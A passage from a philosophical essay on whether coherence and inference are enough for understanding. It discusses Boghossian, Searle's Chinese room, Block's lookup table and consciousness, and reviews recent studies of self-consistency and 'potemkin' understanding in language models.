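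In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) answers both worries. He says that in basic cases it simply strikes the thinker that the conclusion follows, so she needs no inference to arrive at the taking. He also thinks she can use the taking without a further inference, and compares her to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left. When it does, he plays one without first inferring that he should. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the player does infer, but too quickly to notice. According to Smithies, the player believes that the ball is coming to his left, combines this belief with his intention, and forms a new intention to play a backhand now.

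Another reply is that taking is a disposition or an ability. Taking claims 1 and 2 to support claim 3 would mean being disposed to infer conclusions like claim 3 from claims like 1 and 2, and to give up the conclusion when a premise fails. This disposition adds no premise, so the regress never starts. The account would also fit the operative ledger, which is disposed to do both.

Boghossian denies that grasping a rule consists in having a disposition to reason in accordance with it. A rule like modus ponens covers infinitely many cases, while a thinker's dispositions are finite, which is the difficulty Kripke raised about "plus". He also thinks that someone moves from premises to conclusions *because* she grasps the rule, and a disposition to make those moves can't explain itself. For a similar reason, he denies that taking the premises to support the conclusion consists in being ready to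 cite them if anyone asks. A person's statement that R was her reason may be very good evidence that it was, but the statement can't make R her reason.

An ability might do better if it involved some grasp of what the claims mean. *Inference without Regress* proposes that to infer is to understand the premises and the conclusion well enough to see that the premises cannot be true and the conclusion false. This accounts for the Tortoise, who presumably doesn't understand A and B as well as he claims to. But it does not help the sufficiency claim. If a machine must understand its claims before it can infer anything from them, its inferences cannot be part of what makes up that understanding.

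Several philosophers think Boghossian should give up the taking condition. Smithies describes a toddler who hears the front door and calls out "Dada!" She has surely inferred that her father is home, yet she has no concept of one thing supporting another. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) argue that inference doesn't require representing the premises as supporting the conclusion, though they find it plausible that it requires treating them as support. The operative ledger seems to treat claims 1 and 2 as support for claim 3, since it asserts claim 3 because of them and retracts it without them.

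Even so, these critics don't simply count the ledger as a case of inference. Smithies, like McHugh and Way, takes inference to be something a thinker does, not something that happens in one of her subsystems, and it is unclear who the thinker would be in the ledger's case. Boghossian explicitly excludes machines because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning; at most, we hold their designers, builders or users responsible. Smithies answers that we don't hold toddlers responsible for their reasoning either, yet they believe and act for reasons.

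So the operative ledger meets the causal part of basing, and the dispute is about whether using premises in this way amounts to seeing that they support a conclusion. Suppose a careless designer adds the rule "from 'if A then B' and B, infer A", and the ledger already contains "if the river is high, the bridge is closed". When a road crew reports that the bridge is closed, the ledger concludes that the river is high. It records its reason correctly and would retract the conclusion if the crew withdrew the report, so it passes the premise-removal test with a bad rule just as it would with a good one. A child who made the same mistake could recognize it if someone mentioned that roadworks also close bridges.

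The designer could add a routine that checks each of the ledger's rules against the possible combinations of truth and falsity. The routine would delete the rule that infers A from "if A then B" and B, because both premises can be true while A is false. Someone who thinks of taking as an ability may say that the ledger can now tell good support from bad, at least for rules of this kind. Boghossian could reply that the ledger has only acquired another routine, which it follows without seeing why a rule that leads from truth to falsehood is bad.

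## Searle's Chinese room, Block's lookup table and the experience of understanding

One way to test whether following a routine produces understanding is to have a person carry it out. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes. The rules tell him how to match the batches with one another and which characters to pass out. Unknown to him, the batches are a story, background information for stories of that kind, and questions about the story, and the characters he passes out are answers that a native speaker might have written. He can also answer questions about stories in English, but he does so by understanding the stories and questions.

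In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale built programs that could answer questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail. Searle wanted to refute the claim that the program therefore understood the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his argument roughly as follows.

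1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs this program thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without thereby understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle later argued more generally that no program is enough for a mind, because programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content. David Chalmers parodied this by arguing that a recipe is purely formal, that form is not enough for crumbliness, and that following a recipe therefore can't produce a crumbly cake. The parody is a reminder that a machine running a program has effects that the written program doesn't have. It is a weaker objection to the original Chinese room example, because somebody in the room is running the program.

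### The ledger in the room

Nothing in Searle's story requires the answers to fit together from one day to the next, so a defender of the sufficiency claim might suspect that coherence is what the room lacks. Suppose, then, that a clerk who reads only English takes over the work of the ledger. The entries are Chinese sentences on numbered cards, and the cards that the ledger currently accepts lie in a tray. The clerk has a rule book in English with instructions like these:

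- If a card begins with one particular shape and has another in the middle, and the characters between them match a second card in the tray, copy the characters after the middle shape onto a new card. Write the numbers of the two cards on the back.
- If the tray contains two cards that the list of conflicts pairs together, follow the numbers on their backs to the cards they came from. Take one of those out of the tray, and then every card that depended on it.
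- If a slip arrives with the characters from a card followed by a certain shape, copy out the cards whose numbers are on the back of that card.

From outside, the room behaves just as the ledger did, so it seems to fit P2 equally well.

Unlike Searle's original, this room keeps a record of what it has said. Its answers to "why?" are also accurate, because the cards the clerk copies out are the ones that led him to write the new card. He can see that card 3 depends on cards 1 and 2, and if he is good at puzzles he may notice that two of the shapes work as "if" and "then" do in English, as one would expect if logical words get their meaning from rules of inference. But he can't tell from the cards that they are about a bridge, since they could equally be about the feverish child or the match. He still does everything by shape, and somebody who could read Chinese still had to draw up the list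 of conflicts. Adding cards that explain the rules in Chinese wouldn't help him, just as extra premises didn't help Achilles.

Searle expected the reply that the clerk, or the ledger, understands a little. He understood French less well than English, German less well than French, and Chinese not at all, and he held that the computer's understanding is likewise "zero". A clerk who has worked out which shape means "if" is a slightly awkward case, because he now knows something about Chinese. But he recognised the pattern from English, and the rules would have worked just as well if he hadn't.

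### Two agents in one head

According to the systems reply, the clerk is only one part of a system that also includes the cards, the tray and the rule book, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the clerk could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

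This answer assumes that if some part of a person understood Chinese, the person would too. Jack Copeland objected that modules in our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole argued that if Searle memorised the program, he would be more like two people in one head. If someone asked him in Chinese what he had eaten for breakfast, the reply would not be Searle's, since nothing Searle remembered or believed would have contributed to it.

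The ledger makes this rejoinder more exact. Suppose that the clerk has memorised everything, and that he crossed the bridge on his way to work. If a visitor asks him in English whether the bridge is open, he says that it is. If she asks in Chinese, he produces characters which say that it is closed because the river is above four metres. Neither answer leads him to revise the other, and he could go on like this for years. If claims belong to the same agent only when a conflict between them calls for revision, there are two sets of commitments here and perhaps two agents. Coherence therefore offers a principled way to identify whose answers the Chinese ones are, which the systems reply otherwise leaves vague, but it doesn't follow that any second agent understands them.

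Searle had considered the suggestion that a man might contain two subsystems, but he thought the two were not remotely alike. On his account, the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also argued that if having a program between input and output were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too, since they take things in, process them and put things out. In his view, the systems reply assumes what it should prove. That is a fair complaint about anyone whose only evidence is that the answers are right. But Searle's evidence is that *he* would understand nothing, which shows little about a second agent whose thoughts he could not report.

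The robot reply gives the system a camera and motors, and Searle answers that the camera would only send the clerk more symbols.

A recent objection is that the example is out of date. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* points out that Searle's rules lead directly from characters to characters, whereas a large language model places words in a space arranged by meaning and uses that arrangement to choose its reply. But given enough time, the clerk could also work through a model's arithmetic with a pencil without learning what the numbers stood for. The room is therefore as good an argument against language models as it is against Schank's programs, and the systems reply is available in both cases.

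### A table of every conversation

Searle's clerk at least derives some cards from others, whereas the machine that the philosopher Ned Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) derives nothing. Turing had compared his test to an oral examination, which, as Rapaport notes, he thought could reveal whether a candidate really understood something or had "learnt it parrot fashion". Block's machine has memorised answers for every possible examination in this way.

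1. The programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly. They might model the replies on a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
2. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

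Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation contains perhaps a hundred sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. Even ten sentences give 10¹⁵⁰. The programmers can save work by arranging the conversations as a branching tree, with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If she speaks first in a ten-sentence conversation, she has five turns, and they need about (10¹⁵)⁵ = 10⁷⁵ replies. A billion programmers who each wrote a billion replies a second would take 10⁵⁷ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

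Block replies that this doesn't matter. His opponents say that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and a claim about what something is has to hold in every possible case. According to Block, the machine has that capacity but only "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block's machine would also pass every test of coherence that a tester could carry out in an hour's conversation. When she asks about the bridge, it answers that the bridge is closed, and when she asks why, it mentions the river. If she tells it that the gauge has jammed, it retracts its claim about the bridge. The machine never infers one claim from another, but it passes even the premise-removal test when she removes the premise in conversation, because the programmers who wrote that branch saw what ought to follow.

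Editing the machine's stored replies shows how it differs from the ledger. Suppose an engineer changes one reply in the tree from "The bridge is closed" to "The bridge is open". The machine types the new reply but continues down the same branch, so if the interrogator asks why, it still replies that the river is too high. If the engineer changes claim 1 in the ledger, however, the ledger stops deriving claim 3. Block's table therefore meets a coherence requirement that concerns only an agent's replies, but fails one that requires the agent's justification records to produce its assertions. P2 requires a justification record, and if that record has to produce the agent's assertions, Block's machine is not a counterexample to the argument for sufficiency. The machine does rule out a weaker version, on which an agent can justify, apply and revise a claim if it always says the right thing.

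How much this helps a defender of coherence depends on what else the structure must include. Block shows at most that one kind of processing is not intelligent. He says it lacks "richness" but admits he can't say much about what richness is. The ledger has somewhat more richness than the table, though its list of conflicts is itself a small lookup table.

Making some inferences internally is not enough either. Block also imagines a robot whose computer holds a complete description of your psychology. When someone asks for your favourite philosopher, you think about it and say "Heraclitus". Asked the same question, the robot deduces from the description that you would make that noise, and makes it. Its inferences are real, but they are about you rather than Heraclitus, and Block thinks the robot arguably isn't thinking your thoughts at all. A ledger could do the same if it stored facts about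 what the operator accepts and deduced that she would say the bridge was closed. A structural criterion would therefore have to require the agent to infer its assertions from its own commitments, not from a theory of someone else's.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The obvious behavioural difference is that the machine has nothing to say once the hour is up. Block answers that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. One may reply that a person could go on if she had more memory and didn't die, but that is a claim about the mechanisms inside her. Daniel Dennett suggests that the sensible replies must come from a process that avoids an explosive search. This may well be a good condition, but applying it also requires looking inside the machine.

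### The experience of understanding

The clerk has no sense of what the cards mean, whereas a Chinese speaker who glanced at them could hardly help understanding them. Some philosophers think this difference in experience is part of understanding itself. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson compares two men listening to the news in French. Jacques speaks only French and Jack speaks only English. Both hear much the same sounds, but their experiences differ because Jacques hears what has happened in the world and Jack hears a stream of foreign speech.

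The example is good evidence that people experience understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding consists in that experience. A tourist who knows a little French may have the experience and still be quite wrong about what the newsreader said.

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), David Bourget argues for the stronger view that a person grasps a claim through conscious experience. The other theory he considers is that she grasps it if it has the right inferential role in her thinking. Someone who has never seen colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red, but Bourget thinks she doesn't grasp that claim. If she is a colour scientist, she may be able to draw nearly all the inferences about red that other people draw, so the case directly challenges anyone who explains grasping by coherence.

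However, she can read the sentence "ripe tomatoes are red", pass it on and dispute it. She seems to understand it in the modest sense that matters here, which suggests that grasping in Bourget's sense is a further achievement. It is also hard to say which experience plays the role for "the bridge is closed until further notice" that seeing red plays for "red".

Searle hardly mentioned consciousness in his 1980 argument. Thirty years later he said the room had shown that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the original argument doesn't directly support this. In the meantime he had argued that consciousness and intentionality are connected. According to Nonzero, he held that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could become conscious.

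Searle argued for this around 1990 from the way a thought presents its object. A man who has never heard of chemistry may want water without wanting H₂O, although he would reach for the same glass either way. When he consciously thinks of a drink, he thinks of it as water. When he is asleep, there is only brain activity, which Searle held counts as a desire for water rather than H₂O only because it can give rise to the conscious thought. On this view, nothing in the ledger is about a bridge in its own right unless something in the ledger could become conscious.

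An inferentialist can explain the man's desire differently. If someone tells him "here is some water", he will hold out his hand, but if they say "here is some H₂O", he will ask what that is. The desire for water and the desire for H₂O have different connections with his beliefs, whether he is asleep or awake. The ledger can likewise store "the river" and "the county's longest waterway" as separate names with different consequences. The water example doesn't establish Searle's claim that no facts about behaviour or brain activity could settle which desire the man has.

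### Understanding as an ability

Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle thought it was a mistake to look for understanding in experience. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a man who watches someone write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and exclaims that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula aₙ = n² + n − 1, or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or only felt that it was easy. Whatever he felt, even if it was nothing in particular, writing 41, 55 and 71 next would show that he had understood the series, and writing 40 would show that he had not.

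Ryle took a similar view of intelligence in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In a passage that Block quotes, he says that when we judge whether a performance is intelligent, we inquire into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not causes. P1 belongs to this tradition because it explains understanding by what an agent can do with a claim.

Someone who takes understanding to be an ability can agree with Searle about the clerk without appealing to experience. Even after memorising the rules, the clerk can't translate a card into English, or turn his own car round because of what the card means. Block's table is harder for this view, because Ryle contrasted capacities with causes, and the table seems to have the capacity to reply while lacking the right causes. An ability theorist who wants to deny that the table understands has to say something about how the ability works.

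People also seem to understand some things without any accompanying experience. A driver who is arguing with his passenger sees the sign "Bridge closed", turns round, and can't remember having read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hears the question "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and correctly answers 12, but whose conscious experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If his answers always fit the questions that people actually ask, it seems odd to say that he doesn't understand those questions because he has the wrong experiences. Searle can accept the driver's case, because he requires only that the driver's state *could* have become conscious. The second case is harder for him to explain, but it isn't clear that such a person is possible.

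### What each side would have to show

Functionalists hold that a state's causal role makes it mental, whatever the system is made of. Many of them think Searle's argument appeals to us only because he asks us to imagine being the clerk. William Lycan asked Block to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's sensory cortex. Block would see only molecules bouncing about and might wrongly find it absurd that they had anything to do with anyone's experience. Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. They might find it just as absurd that together they understood English.

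This weakens Searle's evidence without supporting functionalism. Functionalists would still have to say which organisation is enough for understanding, and their answer should exclude the stomach and the table for a better reason than our wanting to exclude them. Block proposes that the causal relations among a system's states must mirror those among ours. By that standard, the ledger falls far short, since the operator's belief that the bridge is closed affects when she leaves home, what she tells the bus driver and whether she worries about the ambulance.

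Searle would have to say what a brain has that a program lacks. He called it the brain's "causal powers" and thought that other materials might have them too, but he left it to science to find out which. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a woman's brain cells one by one with chips that did the same job. On Searle's view, she would go on talking exactly as before but would at some point stop meaning anything by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if real understanding makes no difference to what anyone does, evolution could not have selected for it. Neither point refutes Searle, but both put pressure on him to explain why such a woman would have lost her understanding, and not only her experience.

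That is a reason to ask separately whether an agent understands and whether it is conscious, even if one suspects the answers are connected. The clerk is conscious but understands none of the cards, so consciousness is not sufficient for understanding. Nobody has an equally clear example of the reverse, an agent that understands sentences but has never been conscious. Freeman leaves experience out of his account of intelligence, so he needs such an agent to be possible.

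The word "understand" can refer to what a system can do with language or to what it is like to follow a conversation, and the two are easy to confuse. In 2024, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT told a user that it understood English words and, minutes later, that it didn't truly understand meaning "in the human sense". These answers are consistent if the first was about ability and the second about experience. A tester would need to determine which sense each answer used before treating them as a contradiction.

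## What coherence is evidence of, and whether understanding requires it

Someone who really does contradict herself may still understand both claims. The commuter who believes that the bridge is closed and that the bus will cross it today hasn't put the two beliefs together. David Lewis described holding inconsistent beliefs for much longer. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he relied on different ones on different occasions, and nobody would conclude that he didn't know what "the street runs east to west" means.

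### Understanding with inconsistent beliefs

A defender of necessity may call such cases oversights and say that an agent who understands its claims would remove any inconsistency it noticed. The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, makes this hard to maintain. Suppose a historian writes a book about the county's bridges that contains 300 claims. She has checked each of them and asserts each of them. She also knows that every book of this kind has contained mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers must contain some too. If the claims are s₁ to s₃₀₀, she believes every one of them and also believes

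not (s₁ and s₂ and … and s₃₀₀).

These 301 beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. If each claim has a 0.99 chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The historian knows about the inconsistency, and she would be less reasonable if she removed it by deleting the preface or dropping a claim at random. Some philosophers reply that she doesn't strictly believe the claims and is only very confident of each. Whether or not they are right about belief, she understands every sentence in her book. A list of conflicting pairs like the ledger's wouldn't show the inconsistency, because no two of the 301 sentences conflict.

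Checking that one's beliefs are consistent would also be very hard. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak considered doing this with a truth table, which needs 2ⁿ lines for n logically independent beliefs. He concluded that 138 beliefs would be too many even for a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton and ran for 20 billion years, then the estimated age of the universe.

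The arithmetic is correct. Light crosses a proton in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, and 20 billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer could check about 1.1 × 10⁴¹ lines. A table for 138 beliefs has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines. With the current estimate of 13.8 billion years, 136 beliefs are already too many. The limit changes so little because each extra belief doubles the number of lines.

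The calculation assumes the computer uses truth tables. Other methods are far quicker on most problems, and ordinary software can check formulas with thousands of simple sentences. But nobody has found a method that is quick in every case, and most computer scientists doubt there is one. So an agent can be consistent about most things, but a theory that required guaranteed consistency for understanding would imply that nobody understands anything.

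Timothy Williamson argued in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that understanding doesn't require a speaker to accept even obvious truths. He described two speakers who don't accept "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and conspiracy theories have convinced him that foxes have never existed, so he thinks the sentence is false. Stephen believes that foxes exist, but he thinks that a statement about a borderline case is neither true nor false. Some female ancestors of foxes were borderline foxes, so in his view "if this is a vixen, this is a vixen" isn't true of them, and he won't assent to the general claim.

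Peter and Stephen learned English in the usual way, and they argue about vixens with colleagues, who find their theories odd but don't think they have misunderstood "every" or "vixen". Williamson concludes that a speaker can reject any particular sentence or inference and still understand the words in it, because her competence elsewhere makes up for it. This seems right, but it depends on her being competent elsewhere. Peter, for example, would change his mind if he came to believe that the animal in front of him was a vixen. It doesn't follow that a speaker could still understand the words if she went wrong at every point at once.

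### A weaker requirement

Suppose a man says the bridge is closed, drives onto it, and tells his passenger that it is open to traffic. She reminds him of what he said. He agrees that he said it, says he still believes it, and sees nothing to explain. If he always used "closed" in this way, there would be no reason to think he meant *closed* by it.

Donald Davidson held that if we can't interpret a creature as having largely consistent beliefs, we have no reason to count it as believing or saying anything. On this view, an agent must be somewhat coherent to mean anything at all. Davidson's premise about a fully informed interpreter rules out the objection that the interpreter may not be clever enough to make sense of a very unusual creature. Someone who rejects that premise can still accept that an agent that seems incoherent everywhere gives us no grounds for saying what it believes.

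Neither version specifies how much incoherence is too much. Cherniak proposed the deliberately modest condition that an agent with beliefs would sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arose among them. The commuter and Lewis meet this condition easily, but the man on the bridge might not.

Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021) gives a more exact account, on which having certain attitudes partly consists in being disposed not to combine them with certain others. A combination is incoherent if the nature of the attitudes disposes anyone who has them all to give up at least one when the combination is fully transparent to her. Roughly, this means she is aware of having them all and isn't deceiving herself or keeping them separate in her mind. When someone points out to the commuter that the bus can't cross a closed bridge, she will stop believing either that the bridge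 is closed or that the bus will cross. If she had no tendency to do this, we would doubt that she had believed both.

The historian is fully aware of her 301 beliefs and has no such tendency. By Worsnip's test, then, her beliefs seem inconsistent but not incoherent, which would explain why her case seems so different from the commuter's.

Worsnip's claim is about attitudes such as belief, but a speaker can assert what she doesn't believe, as the creationist teacher does in her lesson on evolution. To cover her, the requirement would have to apply to the commitments she acknowledges as a teacher, and it plausibly does. If she added that *Homo sapiens* had no ancestors, and saw no need to choose between the two statements, her pupils would wonder what she meant by "evolved".

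An agent can therefore understand what it asserts without all of its commitments being consistent and supporting one another, but it probably needs some readiness to revise them when it notices a conflict. The ledger has something like this readiness, since it withdraws a claim when its list shows a conflict. But even if belief involves a disposition to revise, it doesn't follow that whatever has the disposition has beliefs.

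### What happens when every agent passes

If understanding requires some readiness to revise, an agent with no such readiness does not understand its claims. Having this readiness is only evidence of understanding, and the evidence is weaker the more agents have the readiness without understanding anything.

Suppose that one agent in five understands what it asserts, and that a tester gives all of them the same coherence test. An agent that understands passes with probability 0.9, and one that doesn't passes with probability 0.3. If an agent passes, the probability that it understands is

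P(U | C) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

Passing more than doubles the probability that the agent understands, but the agent still probably understands nothing. Failing is stronger evidence in this example, because it lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.03.

Suppose a designer adds a filter that checks each agent's answers and rewrites any that conflict. Every agent then passes the coherence test, so the tester can't learn from the result whether any of them understands what it asserts.

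| Out of 100 agents | Understand | Do not understand | Share of passing agents that understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 20 | 80 | |
| Pass without the filter | 18 | 24 | 18/42, about 0.43 |
| Pass with the filter | 20 | 80 | 20/100, or 0.2 |

The filter needn't be perfect to have this effect. If it enables nine out of ten agents that would have failed to pass, agents with understanding pass with probability 0.99 and the others with probability 0.93. The posterior is then about 0.21. The tester could recover the lost evidence by looking at the answers before the filter changed them, or by counting how often it changed them. With the ledger, the tester has nothing earlier to look at, because its conflict checker is the only thing that makes it coherent.

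Training is a less clear case, because models rewarded for coherent answers may learn to give them by coming to understand their claims better, or in some other way. If they do come to understand their claims better, the prior of 0.2 is out of date, because more agents now understand. But if all the agents pass the test, we can't tell from the results which happened.

People may also disagree about the figure of 0.3 for philosophical reasons. Someone who thinks that Searle's clerk and Block's lookup table understand nothing has two examples of systems that could pass without understanding, and may set this probability close to 0.9. Someone who thinks such systems are too far-fetched to matter in practice may set it near zero. Both can accept the formula, and a transcript of the test won't resolve their disagreement.

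### Defining a concept and using it

With people, a tester can often estimate these probabilities from experience. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. A pupil who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

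Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts strings, such as possible definitions or examples, into valid uses (1) and invalid ones (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that gets them all right is f\*. A language model may have misunderstandings that no human has, so it could get every question in a keystone right even if its f differs from f\*. They call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only façades. In Bayesian terms, the probability of passing a keystone without understanding is low for people but might be high for a model.

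"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" looked for potemkins by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones.

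The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so the models got about 28% of the classifications wrong. (A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three figures, but according to the paper only the classification scores were rescaled.)

A second experiment tested coherence directly. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, classified it as one or the other. On the same kind of scale, incoherence ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, so about a third of GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier output.

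A comparison of the two experiments shows that the models whose answers agreed with each other most weren't consistently better at using the concepts. This is a problem for treating coherence as a sign of understanding.

| Model | Incoherence | Failure in classifying | Failure in producing | Failure in editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
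| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself far more than DeepSeek-R1 did, but it was better at producing and editing examples. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, and a model could stay coherent by producing only easy examples. Still, in this sample coherence was a poor guide to whether a model could use a concept it had defined.

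It is less clear that the failures show a lack of understanding. The forum post objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes, but they did not test a comparison group. When they made correct classifications an entry requirement alongside the definition, the models' later success was only modestly more likely.

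The kind of failure matters too. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. This looks more like a lack of skill than a lack of understanding, since someone who can't write a sonnet may still know what one is. Failing to recognise a slant rhyme after defining one looks more like a lack of understanding, because recognising examples is much of what the definition is for. If a model could explain a concept, recognise examples of it and produce its own, with examples it couldn't have met in training, that would be much better evidence of understanding than the definition alone.

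These models are also old. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 18,574 papers on language models, finds that published evaluations often use models well behind the best available and that this lag is growing. Two studies of more recent models found that related gaps had narrowed but not closed, though neither repeated the potemkin experiment. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well a model judges proposed answers with how well it lists the acceptable ones. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 and one of Anthropic's Opus models scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on one kind of task. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and the Opus model 0.08 lower. On numerical tasks, the gap was 0.04 for GPT-5.1 and 0.14 for the Opus model. But people also find it hard to list everything they would accept. When they try to name every capital in Europe, they leave out some that they would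 recognise at once.

The other study, *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), divided forecasting questions among Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came in groups of rival outcomes from a betting market, and the combined forecasts were at least slightly incoherent in 97.8% of cases. This error averaged 0.072, against 0.118 for a group of weaker models. The result matters for building an agent out of several models, but it is poor evidence about what any of them understands, because four sensible people who separately forecast different parts of the same election would probably also give probabilities that don't add up.

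### Steps that a model rejects on their own

A conflict within one model is stronger evidence, and some of the clearest examples come from logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) applies the idea of commitment to proofs. A model that writes a proof ought to accept each step when asked about it separately.

Models were given 300 problems in propositional logic. Each required a proof with steps of the form "p from p₁, …, pₙ", and a program could check every step. In one proof, GPT-5.2 wrongly inferred A₁₅ from "A₁₆ or A₁₅". In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A₄ from "if A₄ then A₁₀" and A₁₀. The careless designer's rule for the ledger contained the same mistake, since it allowed a high river to be inferred from a closed bridge.

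Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested nine of the strongest models on faulty steps from the models' own proofs. They took one such step from each affected proof and asked the model that wrote it whether the conclusion followed. The number of affected proofs ranged from 58 for GPT-5.2 to 161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rejected every faulty step, gave suitable counterexamples, and rated the questions as easy, with an average difficulty below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

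Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn these counts into an epistemic stability index. If r is the share of a model's proofs that conflict with its own separate judgements, then

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5r) / log 6.

The index is 1 if there are no conflicts and 0 if every proof contains one. For GPT-5.2, 58 of 300 proofs conflicted with its own judgements, so r is about 0.19 and the index is 0.62. The index isn't a probability, because its logarithm penalises small numbers of conflicts more heavily. Arkoudas and Batzoglou treat it as one when they say that a proof by GPT-5.2 has a nearly 40% chance of conflicting with its judgements, when the actual share is 19%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 contradicted themselves in more than half of their proofs, and in both cases it was only slightly more than half. Arkoudas and Batzoglou wrongly say that more than half of the models are more likely than not to contradict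 themselves in a given proof.

Most of these errors seem best explained as ordinary lapses. One way to tell a lapse from a misunderstanding is to draw the speaker's attention to what she said without telling her what is wrong with it. If she corrects it at once, she probably understood it. The models passed this test every time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that GPT-5.2 also made fewer than one logical error per hundred lines of proof. They think a competent mathematician would not make such elementary mistakes. They may be right, but a mathematician who had to write 300 long proofs in meaningless symbols without checking any of them might make such mistakes too.

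The index can even reward misunderstanding. Suppose a student sincerely thinks that one can infer A from "if A then B" and B. If he makes this mistake in his proofs and defends it when his teacher asks about it, he gets a perfect score. Gemini 3.1 Pro plainly has a better grasp of "if", but it gets a lower score because it recognises the mistake. Arkoudas and Batzoglou similarly acknowledge that low stability can be a sign of knowledge that a model has but fails to use. The index is informative only together with a measure of whether the model's judgements are correct.

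Success would not show much by itself either. A designer could remove most of the conflicts by sending each step of a draft back to the model as a separate question and deleting the steps it rejected. This would work for the same reason that every agent passed once it had a filter.

### Coherent explanations of successes and failures

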